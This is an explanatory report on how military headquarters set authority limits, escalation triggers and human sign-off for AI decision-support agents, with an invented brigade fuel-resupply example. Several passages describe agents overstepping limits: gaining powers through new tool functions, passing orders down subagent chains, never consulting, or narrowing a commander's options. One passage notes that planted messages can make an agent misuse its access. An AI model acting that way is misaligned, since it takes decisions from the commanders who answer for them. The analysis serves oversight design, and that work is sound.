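# Limits of authority, escalation triggers and human sign-off for AI agents in military headquarters

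## Command authority and the arrival of AI agents in headquarters

A decision-support agent is AI software that prepares or carries out staff work for a military commander. A person gives it a goal, such as finding airfields for a dozen displaced tanker aircraft or keeping a forecast of ammunition stocks up to date, and it works towards that goal over several steps, using data and other programs. These agents spread through the United States armed forces in 2026, and at least one American command used them in a war.

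A headquarters that takes in such an agent has to set the agent's authority boundary, which is the stated limit on what it may decide or do without asking a person. An escalation trigger is a condition that obliges the agent to pass a decision to a person. Sign-off is approval by a named person who has the authority to give it, and it must come before the action takes effect. Armed forces developed versions of all three for people long before there was software to apply them to, so it makes sense to start with the human arrangement.

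### Command, control and the staff

Command and control is the authority and direction that a properly appointed commander exercises over assigned forces to carry out a mission. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, start from a 2010 US Department of Defense definition and distinguish command, which sets the intent and initial conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions as events unfold. A general who decides that a division's supplies will come in through one port is exercising command, and someone who reroutes two ships when the port closes is exercising control. The definition does not specify who performs either function or by what means, so one can describe a job moving from an officer to a program without first settling whether doctrine allows the move.

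Commanders do very little of this alone. A staff exists because no single person can absorb the intelligence, the changing state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply constraints while also making a steady stream of decisions, as a War on the Rocks article on AI and the size of headquarters explains. Each staff section covers one area and keeps a running estimate, its constantly updated judgement of what that area means for the mission. The logistics section's estimate might include fuel on hand, daily consumption and the number of working trucks, but the useful part is the conclusion that the division can advance for two days and then has to stop. The US Army has found that staffs often present raw data without such conclusions, and commanders leave the briefing without what they need to decide. When the staff does its job, it uses the estimates to develop courses of action, each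 a complete candidate plan, and the commander chooses one.

Staffs have also grown, which an international relations scholar and US Army reserve officer attributes, in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, to the addition of air, space and information to land and sea operations. As staffs grow, returns diminish, coordination becomes very difficult, and sprawling command posts become easy targets for artillery and drones. Each new specialty's work must be reconciled with that of all the others, so going from five sections to ten raises the number of pairs to keep consistent from ten to forty-five.

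The case for agents begins with that burden, because collecting data and assembling briefings takes many staff hours but little judgement. An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to cut the part of a headquarters that produces information, while mostly sparing the people who coordinate that information and answer for it. Producing information and answering for it are harder to separate than this proposal suggests, because of how authority works among people.

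### Delegation between people

A commander can delegate authority but keeps the responsibility. For example, a commander may let the logistics chief decide to release stocks up to some quantity or reroute convoys within some area. If a convoy then drives into an ambush, the commander still answers for it to the next commander up. A workable delegation therefore has to specify what kind of decisions it covers, how large they can be, how long it lasts, and when the subordinate must come back and ask.

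No set of limits on authority covers every situation, because events depart from plans. Commanders therefore issue a commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit. Under mission command, the doctrine built around this statement, the commander sets out what to achieve and why, and the subordinates closest to events decide how. The doctrine depends on trust and on subordinates who understand much that the order leaves out. Whether software can take part in such an arrangement is disputed.

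The usual argument for doing all of this faster comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer. In his observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, each side observes events, interprets them, chooses a response and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. Richard and colleagues find the loop a natural starting point for asking what agents might do in command, but point out that it describes a single decision-making entity. It leaves out the limits of anyone's authorisation and the communication between higher and lower headquarters. A NATO refinement, which divides the sequence into collecting, deciding and effecting, has the same gap.

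The gap matters because of decision latency, the time from when a situation requires a decision to when an authorised order takes effect. A headquarters spends part of that time on analysis and part waiting for the right person's approval, and a faster "orient" step does not shorten the wait.

### What makes software an agent

An ordinary planning tool can calculate how long forty trucks need to get from a depot to a forward base, and it stops once it returns the figure. An AI agent can be given a goal, such as keeping that base in fuel for five days, and choose the steps itself. It might check stocks and consumption, find that a bridge on the main route has closed, recalculate, assign the search for another route to a second agent, and draft a movement order. If its connections allow, it can also send the order.

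Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. On their account a system shows it by pursuing an assigned goal without procedural instructions, acting on its surroundings without a person in between, and adapting to circumstances that nobody foresaw. The parts that make this possible are fairly standard:

- A **model**, of the sort that sits behind a chatbot, does the interpreting and selects actions.
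- An **orchestrator**, the control loop around the model, breaks the goal into tasks and calls the model again and again.
- **Tools** are the sensors, databases and other software that the agent can reach.
- **Memory** carries context from one step to the next, and can carry it from one shift of officers to the next.
- **Subagents** take on tasks that the orchestrator passes down, often in plain language, so that one agent's output becomes another's input.

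In one of their invented scenarios, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and produces courses of action over a long planning cycle. It assigns supply modelling, strike options and intelligence collection to separate subagents, then combines their results. When the weather changes or the adversary moves, it reorders its priorities and updates the options without being asked. A second invented agent tracks the readiness of units across a theatre and proposes new tasks for them as they finish old ones or take losses.

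An agent chooses its actions by reasoning about its goal, so designers cannot list them all beforehand, and Richard and colleagues note that a person who delegates a high-level goal frequently leaves the limits of authorisation ambiguous. An agent with memory also changes as it accumulates context, so after three weeks it is not quite the system that somebody approved. Since each step feeds the next, a fair judgement has to cover the trajectory, the whole sequence of the agent's steps, as well as the final plan. An officer who reads only the plan cannot see which reporting system the agent never queried.

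That choice of sources is a decision right, though it rarely looks like one. Richard and colleagues borrow from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes the idea that three things characterise any way of running a force: who decides what, who deals with whom, and who knows what. Agents change all three at once, often without the organisation explicitly deciding that they should. The officer who chooses the feeds for the commander's picture has some influence over the commander. When a program takes over that job, it also takes over that influence, and no order may record the transfer.

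Permission to read can also be sensitive because of what an AI system can infer by combining sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a hypothetical organisation that gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply-chain information, readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Somebody asks which units will have problems over the next 60 days, and the system combines the data into an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in selling security, but the example is sound regardless.

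### Escalation, and the human in or on the loop

Strategists use "escalation" to mean the widening or intensifying of a conflict. In agent design, it means passing a decision up to a reviewer, the person who has to rule on it. The second meaning is the one that matters for authority, and in this sense an agent that escalates often is cautious.

The term "human in the loop" causes more trouble. It and the related term "human on the loop" are familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before its decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. For example, a supply agent with a human in the loop can't send trucks until somebody signs, whereas one with a human on the loop sends them unless somebody objects.

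Officials do not always distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that a human in the loop safeguarded all of his agents' work (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that he described a daily practice in which every team of agents checks in with a human team, which reviews the work and retrains the agents when necessary. The daily check could come before or after the work takes effect. If it comes after, this is human-on-the-loop oversight.

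Eubank's command is still a good example of a headquarters deciding task by task what agents may do unsupervised. A governance board makes these decisions, and the command intends to give agents more freedom as they show what they can do. The command handles cyber defence and attack, but the same procedure would work for logistics.

### Agent Network

Two American programmes dominate the public record. Both belong to the AI Acceleration Strategy that the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced in January 2026. The strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects" include battle-management agents and staff access to commercial AI through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to the department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

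The Department of War launched Agent Network, its AI agents project, on 25 June 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work, with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command as partner headquarters. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the uses as battle management, decision support and targeting. Agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The network builds on work by Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already combines military data for many American headquarters, and by Lumbra, a newer firm that makes software for coordinating agents. MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that officials want one common network so that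 units don't each have to build their own tools.

The department promised that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The first assurance is specific but covers only targets. An order that moves fuel or reassigns a transport unit is covered only by the second, and "in charge" could describe a commander who approves each order or one who supervises a stream of them. MeriTalk reports that the department wants humans in "supervisory roles", which sounds more like a human on the loop than in the loop. The launch release does not list what an agent may do alone.

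The announcement also names no operation that has used Agent Network, and it promises testing "throughout development and fielding". It shows that three commands intend to use the capability, but not that agents are already at work in their planning cells. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme said that offices across the department are deploying agents, that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

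### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is much more ordinary, and far more people use it. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that the department had cleared for controlled unclassified information (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). At first it was mainly a chatbot. The department later added Agent Designer, which lets any of its three million people build agents for multi-step tasks without writing code and share them with a team. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promises tools for everything "from logistics to strategy".

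Pentagon workers built more than 103,000 AI agents for use on unclassified networks within five weeks, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). The official also counted 1.1 million sessions, a session being one use of one agent by one person. That averages about eleven uses per agent, so the number of agents mostly reflects how easy they are to make. Still, some of the most popular agents do core staff work, drafting after-action reports and staff estimates of what an operation would require. A human user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

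The reported user counts for GenAI.mil all exceed a million, but they are inconsistent. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) gives 1.5 million users in the first six months. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's figures from 22 September, which were 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform and about half a million who used it more or less daily. Two days later, a headline read *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). One week's users can hardly outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so officials are probably counting different things.

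ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini as available models at the end of August 2026. Anthropic's Claude did not, because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon that DefenseScoop describes. Officials also plan a bigger change, which is to put the strongest commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks as well. Real operation plans are mostly classified, so the agents of spring 2026 could help with tasks related to operational planning but not with the planning itself. Nobody designed this protection as a limit on authority, and it disappears on a secret network.

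### Agents in a war

The best public evidence of AI agents doing logistics in real operations comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the rest of the American military. On 2 March 2026, three days into the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that the Americans call Operation Epic Fury, Spain blocked access to bases on its territory, and more than a dozen KC-135 tanker aircraft had to leave Rota and Morón. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the command first used AI agents operationally shortly afterwards, when its staff asked their AI tools how much capacity they would have if the tankers went to various other places.

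Transcom put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre and gave them 24 hours to produce a first working version of whatever the operators needed. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they made about 33 apps in two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One app picked out State Department cables relevant to basing and overflight. Another summarised the last day's movements for the commander, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. That job used to take four or five people hours. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that about half of the apps remain in use and that the team orchestrated its agents with a Palantir product inside Maven. It also cautions that the figures come from one official and that the outlet found no independent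 check.

Samuelson's examples mix agents with simpler tools, and a program that summarises cables is an agent only in a weak sense. Every example ends in a summary or an estimate for a person to act on, and in none does an agent order an aircraft to move. He also said that many of the other tools are classified, so his examples cover only the tools that are public.

The use of AI in logistics remains less mature than in targeting. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital chief, praised its work in targeting. But he admits in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the department is "not good at" tying its supply chains into the same data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the same problem when it studied how AI might help with ammunition resupply and the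 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. The main obstacle was access to data, not software. Individual units held much of the data in slides and home-made spreadsheets.

MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, was still working in October to establish a single authoritative source for its figures. The agency's information chief wants the data "SI-ready". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI in official documents, and anyone searching American directives from late 2026 onward will need to know it. Until the data is in order, an agent authorized to reallocate supplies would be relying on stock figures that may be wrong.

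Much less public detail is available on programmes outside the United States. The Chinese military is buying AI decision-support systems for its headquarters. War on the Rocks reports that its procurement documents present these systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. The documents show what the military wants, but not whether the systems work or whether any headquarters uses them. The motive matters because those same officers would review the systems' output.

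## Authority boundaries: what an agent may do without asking

Which of an agent's decisions ever reach a reviewer depends on its authority boundary. A good one reads much like the limits that a commander sets for a junior officer. Suppose that a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, uses an agent to manage its supplies. Part of the agent's written authority might run like this:

> Until 0600 on Thursday, the agent may move up to 5,000 litres of diesel in total between the brigade's battalions, by road within the brigade's area, as long as somebody can still recall the trucks. It may read the brigade's stock, consumption and route reports. It may give subagents read access to those reports but nothing else.

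These three sentences specify eight things: the type of action, the object it affects, the quantity, the duration, the area, the reversibility, the data the agent may consult, and whether it may delegate further. If the staff leave one out, the agent has no limit on it. Without the words "in total", for instance, the 5,000-litre limit would apply to each transfer, and the agent could empty a battalion's tanks in a morning without breaking a rule.

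### The eight dimensions

A permission should specify both the action an agent may take and the object it may act on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for recording what agents may do, notes that a permission can cover an action such as deleting a document, a resource such as medical data, or a combination such as editing a budget report. It also points out that restricting resources is easier than restricting everything an agent might do with them, so a headquarters should expect its technical staff to offer permissions that name only the resource. For example, "The agent has access to the fuel system" would allow the agent both to forecast fuel needs and to divert fuel.

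An agent's actions need a running total, because many small ones can add up to something nobody would have approved. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes rules for military AI agents, suggests an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard its consequences are to undo. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorisation scores 1. The commander sets a budget for the mission, and when the agent has used it up, a person has to authorise more. If sending a loaded convoy by a different road scored 0.2, a budget of 1 would allow five such changes. The budget shows how small actions accumulate, but it also treats five detours as equal to one act that nobody can undo, which few logistics officers would accept.

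Whether an action is reversible depends on how much time has passed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and calls for stricter controls on sending. In logistics, a reversible action often becomes irreversible over time. A fuel transfer is easy to cancel while the trucks are still parked at the supply point. Two hours later, reversing it requires another convoy, and by evening the recipients have put the fuel in their tanks. An authority boundary therefore has to state how long an action counts as reversible.

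Limits on duration and area keep a permission from applying beyond the situation that justified it. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose granting access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends. *Overlaying Governance* adds conditional delegation, in which authority lasts only while a stated condition holds. Its example is a geographical region. A military equivalent might be "until the main attack begins".

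An agent's data access can be limited to reading particular rows of a database. Limits on further delegation matter because a planning agent rarely works alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent handing over a sub-task should pass on only the rights the sub-task needs, and that a separate permission should govern which rights it may pass on at all. Otherwise a subagent that checks road conditions might inherit the power to order fuel, and a planted road report could lead to a false fuel order. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing agentic systems, requires every chain of delegation to lead back to a human in a form the human can interpret.

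The same paper says that the people who will answer for the outcome must decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review beforehand and which nobody may delegate. They must also write these decisions down and revisit them as conditions change. In a brigade, this is the job of the commander, probably working from the logistics officer's draft, not of the contractor who installs the agent. The contractor's default settings will apply, however, if nobody else sets the boundaries.

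### Access rights, goals and levels of autonomy

It is easy to believe that a headquarters has set a boundary when it has actually set something else.

An agent's access rights determine which commands a computer will accept, and they are usually broader than the agent's authority. An agent that books trucks needs permission to write to the transport system, and that permission may also let it cancel another unit's booking. Access rights also stay the same whether the latest stock report is ten minutes old or two days old. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that permission should narrow as the evidence gets thinner, as it does among people. A careful logistics officer who hasn't heard from a battalion since yesterday stops moving its fuel. An attacker may also get the agent to misuse its valid access rights by feeding it a deceptive message.

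A goal leaves the means open. "Keep 2nd Battalion in fuel for five days" is a clear goal, but an agent could achieve it by taking 3rd Battalion's fuel. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, where it may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals of its own. The looser the goal, the more actions the boundary has to rule out. A human subordinate would know without being told that 3rd Battalion needs its fuel too, and whom to call about it.

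A single "level of autonomy" for a whole system can hide differences in the authority it has over each task. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) calls it a misconception to infer that a whole system is autonomous because particular functions are. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with organisations that build safety-critical software, reports that the authority given to AI varied even within a single organisation. One organisation used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old software, while people kept firm control of high-stakes architectural decisions. An interviewee from the car industry described AI as having low authority over the design of the whole system, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over tidying up individual modules.

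*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. An agent can therefore have wide authority and still ask about everything. The worse case is an agent that has hardly any authority but never asks.

### A brigade's resupply agent

The brigade in this invented example has three infantry battalions and an artillery battalion, and it will attack on Thursday morning. Its agent works for the officer who runs supply and transport. The commander has given each of the agent's possible actions one of four marks. "Act" means that the agent goes ahead and keeps a record. "Act and report" means that it goes ahead and tells a named officer at once. "Ask first" means that it needs sign-off before it acts. "Never" means that it may prepare the figures, but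 a person must take the action through the usual channels.

| Action | Mark | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Update each battalion's fuel and ammunition forecast | Act | Reversibility: the agent can recalculate a wrong forecast |
| Reorder rations and common spare parts up to the normal daily amount | Act | Quantity, and the depot can cancel until it loads the trucks |
| Switch a convoy to an alternative route that the brigade has already cleared | Act and report | Area: the route is approved, but escorts and medics must adjust |
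| Send a convoy along a route that nobody has cleared | Ask first | Area and reversibility: the convoy may meet mines or an ambush |
| Divert fuel allocated to another battalion | Ask first | Object: that battalion has built its plan on the fuel |
| Take trucks from the shared pool for the support battalion's own errands | Never | Object: the whole brigade depends on the pool |
| Release the emergency ammunition reserve | Never | Quantity and reversibility: the commander keeps this decision |
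| Give its ordering rights to another agent | Never | Further delegation |

The rule about trucks has a real counterpart in the U.S. Army's *Managing external and internal support requirements*, which describes how a company commander in a brigade's support battalion can receive competing missions from several staff sections. The written procedures therefore have to identify which trucks belong to the common pool, so that nobody in the battalion commits them to the battalion's own jobs. The article suggests handling bulk fuel and water in a similar way. A brigade that has already written such a list for its human staff can copy it for its agents.

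On Wednesday afternoon, shelling closes the main supply route. The agent switches a convoy to the cleared alternative and reports the change. The detour will leave 2nd Battalion 8,000 litres short of fuel by midnight. The agent finds 9,000 litres that are allocated to the artillery and have gone uncollected since Tuesday. The artillery is keeping this fuel so that its guns can move immediately after firing, before the enemy fires back. The stock table doesn't record that reason, so the fuel looks like a surplus. Diverting another unit's fuel is therefore marked "ask first", even when the quantity is small.

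The agent has to ask someone with authority over both battalions. The supply officer of 2nd Battalion would gladly approve the transfer, but the fuel doesn't belong to his battalion.

"Act and report" is useful only if the report arrives while somebody can still do something about it. A message about the convoy's new route is useful when the convoy turns, and much less so in the evening summary. An action's category can also change during an operation. Once the attack begins, combat units need the alternative route, so switching a convoy onto it moves from "act and report" to "ask first". A brigade with bad radios might instead let the agent divert small amounts of fuel without asking, with the exact limits set in its escalation triggers.

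*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formalises this sorting as a "delegation envelope". An action lies inside the envelope only if it passes semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional tests. For a fuel transfer, these might be whether the order covers such a transfer, whether the stock figures support it, whether the required checks have been done, and whether the agent has authority over that fuel. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and escalates or abstains outside it.

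The agent often has to estimate whether a test is met, because it is reading orders and reports in ordinary language. The paper therefore requires a minimum confidence that all four tests hold, and this minimum may rise but never fall as the action becomes more severe. If an agent is 95% sure of each test and the four are independent, it is only about 81% sure that all of them hold, which might be enough for a reorder of rations but surely not for the artillery's fuel. This calculation assumes that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

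### Do the published schemes settle these cases?

Several organisations and researchers have proposed schemes for grading authority, and a brigade would save much work if it could adopt one. To be useful, a scheme must distinguish switching the convoy from diverting the fuel.

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes that the US military replace general talk of humans in or on the loop with three models of authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. Which one applies would depend on the function, the echelon (the level of command) and the consequence. Scale AI sells AI to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in doctrine that makes room for more of it. A larger problem is that the paper doesn't define the three terms. Switching the convoy and diverting the fuel might both count as orchestrating, and the line between advising and recommending is unclear. Scale AI also argues that logistics can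 absorb more machine support sooner than lethal functions can. That is sensible for forecasts but a poor guide to the artillery's fuel, where a logistics decision determines whether the guns survive. The paper's best proposal is for "authority matrices", which would resemble the table above.

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University, writing in a personal capacity, set out five levels of autonomy. An assistive system aggregates data and makes recommendations. An advisory system ranks options and shapes courses of action. Under supervisory autonomy, the system carries out constrained tasks and adjusts them within parameters while a person oversees it. Under conditional autonomy, it selects and executes actions by itself within defined sets of missions. At the highest level, it directs itself across complex environments. The paper gives each level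 a human role, a characteristic risk and a form of engagement to counter that risk. Under supervisory autonomy, for example, the risk is passive monitoring, and the remedy is fixed points of intervention and enforced reviews.

Switching the convoy fits supervisory autonomy well enough. But whether the agent may divert the fuel depends on the "parameters", which the brigade was still trying to work out. The levels depend on a boundary that has to be set separately. Once it is set, they are more useful as a check on whether the person supervising each row of the table is really engaged. Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, and not simply because autonomy increases. They also want the levels to change with the mission and its risks, which at least rules out giving the agent one permanent level.

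The Brazilian paper *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) is much clearer, and ties an agent's permissions to the type of work it is doing. In administrative work, which includes logistics data, the agent may query and consolidate information, but its output is limited to reports and analyses. In operational work it may propose courses of action, always subject to the operational commander's approval. In tactical work it may issue alerts and suggestions, and at the strategic level it produces analyses and scenarios.

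Under these rules the brigade's agent could not switch the convoy, divert the fuel or even reorder rations. This is safe, but it gives up most of what the brigade wanted an agent for. If the convoy counts as operational, the decision to reroute a few trucks would go to the commander of a theatre of operations. The proposal also classes logistics data as non-sensitive, but Garrett Lee's example of the 60-day readiness question casts doubt on that.

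Trumpler and colleagues take a different approach and measure what an agent does. They designed their framework for commercial supply chains, and it yields a score for autonomy:

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks the agent generated itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share on which it consulted someone. The two weights add up to 1, and an organisation that cares more about oversight can put more weight on consultation. If the brigade's agent handles 20 tasks, generates 16 of them itself and consults on 2, its score with equal weights is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.85.

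Suppose the two consultations concerned the uncleared route and the artillery's fuel. That agent is behaving as the brigade intended. Another agent might consult about the layout of the daily report and the name of a file, divert the fuel without asking, and also score 0.85. The score counts questions regardless of subject, so it can't serve as a boundary, but it could still serve as a warning. If the consultation rate falls from 10% to 2% in a week when nobody has changed the table, somebody should find out why.

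Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another with delays. They ran 240 games and varied the agent's instructions over five levels, from a user who drives every decision to a user who only watches. Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were too noisy to support a conclusion on their own. The researchers suggest that firms close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight.

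The experiment can't support that suggestion. Its simulated user was designed to approve every request, so that consultation would not influence what the agents did. The retailer's higher costs therefore can't have come from losing a person's judgement. The retailers also met only 29% of demand on average, against a stated goal of a 95% service level, so they performed poorly at any level of autonomy. In the framework, autonomy is something to monitor, and there is no claim that more of it improves performance.

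### Two reassignments that look alike

Richard and colleagues have constructed a good example of how even a careful table can fail. Their readiness-tracking agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other takes away the unit screening the main effort an hour before the main effort is committed. The main effort is the force whose success matters most at that moment, and a screening unit watches its front or flank and warns it of the enemy. Without the screen, the force would have no warning of the enemy on that side when it is most vulnerable.

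In the software, both actions are the same operation with different values. It ends a unit's current task and immediately assigns it another. A tester who groups similar actions and checks one from each group would put both in the same group. If the tester happened to check the action involving the maintenance unit, the test would pass. Listing all the units and data feeds wouldn't help, according to Richard and colleagues, because the danger is in the combinations the agent generates from them.

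The eight dimensions are only a little better at distinguishing the two proposals at first. Both involve the same type of action, one unit, a similar duration and possibly the same area. A boundary that reads "may reassign one company at a time, for up to twelve hours, within the division's area" permits both. Either unit can be ordered back, but one reassigned an hour before the attack may not have time to return, and once the attack begins, the reassignment can no longer be undone. A single irreversibility score for the reassignment tool would miss this. *The Controllability Trap* includes the urgency of reversal in its score, so its method could catch the difference if somebody scored each reassignment separately, using the attack timetable.

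A rule allowing the agent to move support units but not combat units would prevent it from removing the screen, but would also block harmless moves of combat units in reserve. It would still let the agent move a maintenance unit that is about to recover damaged tanks from a river crossing on which the attack depends.

The two proposals differ in the role that each unit plays in the current plan, so the boundary has to refer to that role. For instance, it could put every unit with a task in support of the main effort under "ask first" from a set time before the attack until the commander lifts the restriction. In terms of the dimensions, the object is "a unit on which the plan currently depends", and the unit's type hardly matters.

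This is difficult in practice because a unit's role is written in the operation order, usually in prose, and changes as the staff amend the order. Either someone maintains a machine-readable list of protected units, or the agent has to infer each unit's role from the text. If the agent isn't confident enough about a unit's role, the severity rule in *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests that it should ask. Some dependencies will appear in neither the order nor the list, because two commanders settled them over the radio. No boundary covers those, which is a good reason to keep the list of permitted reassignments short.

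The distinction between command and control also separates the two cases. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that the commander keep ultimate authority over the mission and its outcomes while AI systems carry out parts of its execution. It favors mission command partly because it lets commanders allocate risk to machines where the benefit justifies it. Moving a maintenance unit is ordinary execution, but removing the screen shifts a risk onto the soldiers of the main effort. The commander should decide how much risk those soldiers carry, even though the software classifies the decision as scheduling.

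None of the graded schemes reliably separates the two reassignments. Scale AI classes both as "battle management", and both could sit at the same level in *Losing the Loop*. Each adds exactly one task to the autonomy score. Scale AI's criterion of consequence would help, but only if somebody first notices that the consequences differ. Under the Brazilian rules, both would go to the commander, who would then have to spot the dangerous one, perhaps in a list of forty.

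### Authority that nobody assigned

An agent can also acquire authority that nobody decided to give it, most directly through its tools. Richard and colleagues write that a system exercises "whatever authority its tools enable", whether or not a commander has authorised it. Suppose the brigade connects its agent to the transport system so that it can book deliveries, and an update to that system later adds a function for reassigning drivers. The agent can then reassign drivers, and it may well do so if that helps it reach its goal. The table still doesn't mention drivers, because the function didn't exist when the commander approved the table. It is safer for the agent to ask first about anything the table doesn't cover, and the brigade should write that rule down as well.

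The same thing can happen through a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They think this range is very wide for current AI systems, since a model generally complies unless a request triggers one of its safety rules. The orchestrator tells a subagent to free up 8,000 litres of fuel for 2nd Battalion, and the subagent finds it in the artillery's supply. Neither agent objects because nothing in the request looks dangerous, and the fuel point receives an instruction that doesn't identify the fuel as the artillery's. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query, but this is a design goal, and a headquarters can't assume that the agent it bought can do this.

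When an agent chooses a commander's sources, its influence can also go unchecked. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains the shared picture for a group of warships and decides which sensors to query, based on its own view of where the picture has gaps. It sets the scope of its own information gathering, and nobody else checks for gaps it has overlooked. The same problem can arise in the brigade, where three battalions report their stocks automatically, while the fourth sends its figures by radio and a clerk types them in when he has time. An agent that relies on the automatic feeds because they are convenient will keep supplying those three battalions, which in effect gives them priority over the fourth.

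The power to shape options works in much the same way. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano argue that when a system ranks, frames and narrows the information people see, it has partly determined their decision before they begin to consider it. They offer this as analysis and report no measurements, but the mechanism is familiar from human staffs. If the agent shows the brigade commander three plans for covering the shortage, and all three take fuel from the artillery, he can choose the timing and route, but the agent has already decided which battalion will lose fuel. This would not breach a boundary that covers only orders and movements, because the agent made a recommendation and a human approved it.

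Trumpler and colleagues rightly count interpreting and prioritising information as delegated authority, alongside planning and coordination. A brigade can do the same in the table by listing the sources that the agent must consult before it forecasts a shortage, and requiring it to state which of them it couldn't reach or found to be out of date. It can also require the agent to include an option that leaves every battalion's allocation unchanged, even if that means delaying part of the attack, and to show which options it discarded and why. These requirements make briefings longer, but they return the decision about taking the artillery's fuel to the person with the authority to make it.

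## Escalation triggers: when an agent must pass a decision to a person

Escalation triggers are circumstances in which an agent must ask a person before acting, and they apply to every action it may otherwise take alone. For example, the brigade's resupply agent may switch a convoy to a cleared route by itself, but it shouldn't do so while two reports disagree about whether the bridge on that route is still standing. The "ask first" mark in the resupply table depends only on the action, so the agent must always ask before it sends a convoy along an uncleared route.

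### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example in the brigade | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A plan would leave one battalion with less than a day's fuel | A minimum that the commander sets |
| Irreversibility | A convoy is about to pass the last place where it can turn round | The convoy's timetable |
| Low confidence | The agent gives its fuel forecast a 60% chance of being right | The agent's own estimate, or a second model's |
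| Doubtful or conflicting data | The stock table shows 9,000 litres, but the fuel point reports empty tanks by radio | The age of each report, and a comparison between sources |
| Conflict with the commander's intent | The cheapest plan takes trucks from the battalion making the main attack | A comparison with the order, which is usually prose |
| Outside the tested range | Another battalion joins the brigade, and nobody has tested the agent with that many | A list of the tested conditions |
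| Cumulative effect | Small transfers have together moved a tenth of the artillery's fuel | A running total that the agent can't alter |

Ordinary software with a clock and a stock table can check for consequence, irreversibility and cumulative effect. Detecting low confidence and conflict with intent mostly depends on the agent judging its own work, so those two triggers are least reliable when its judgement is poor.

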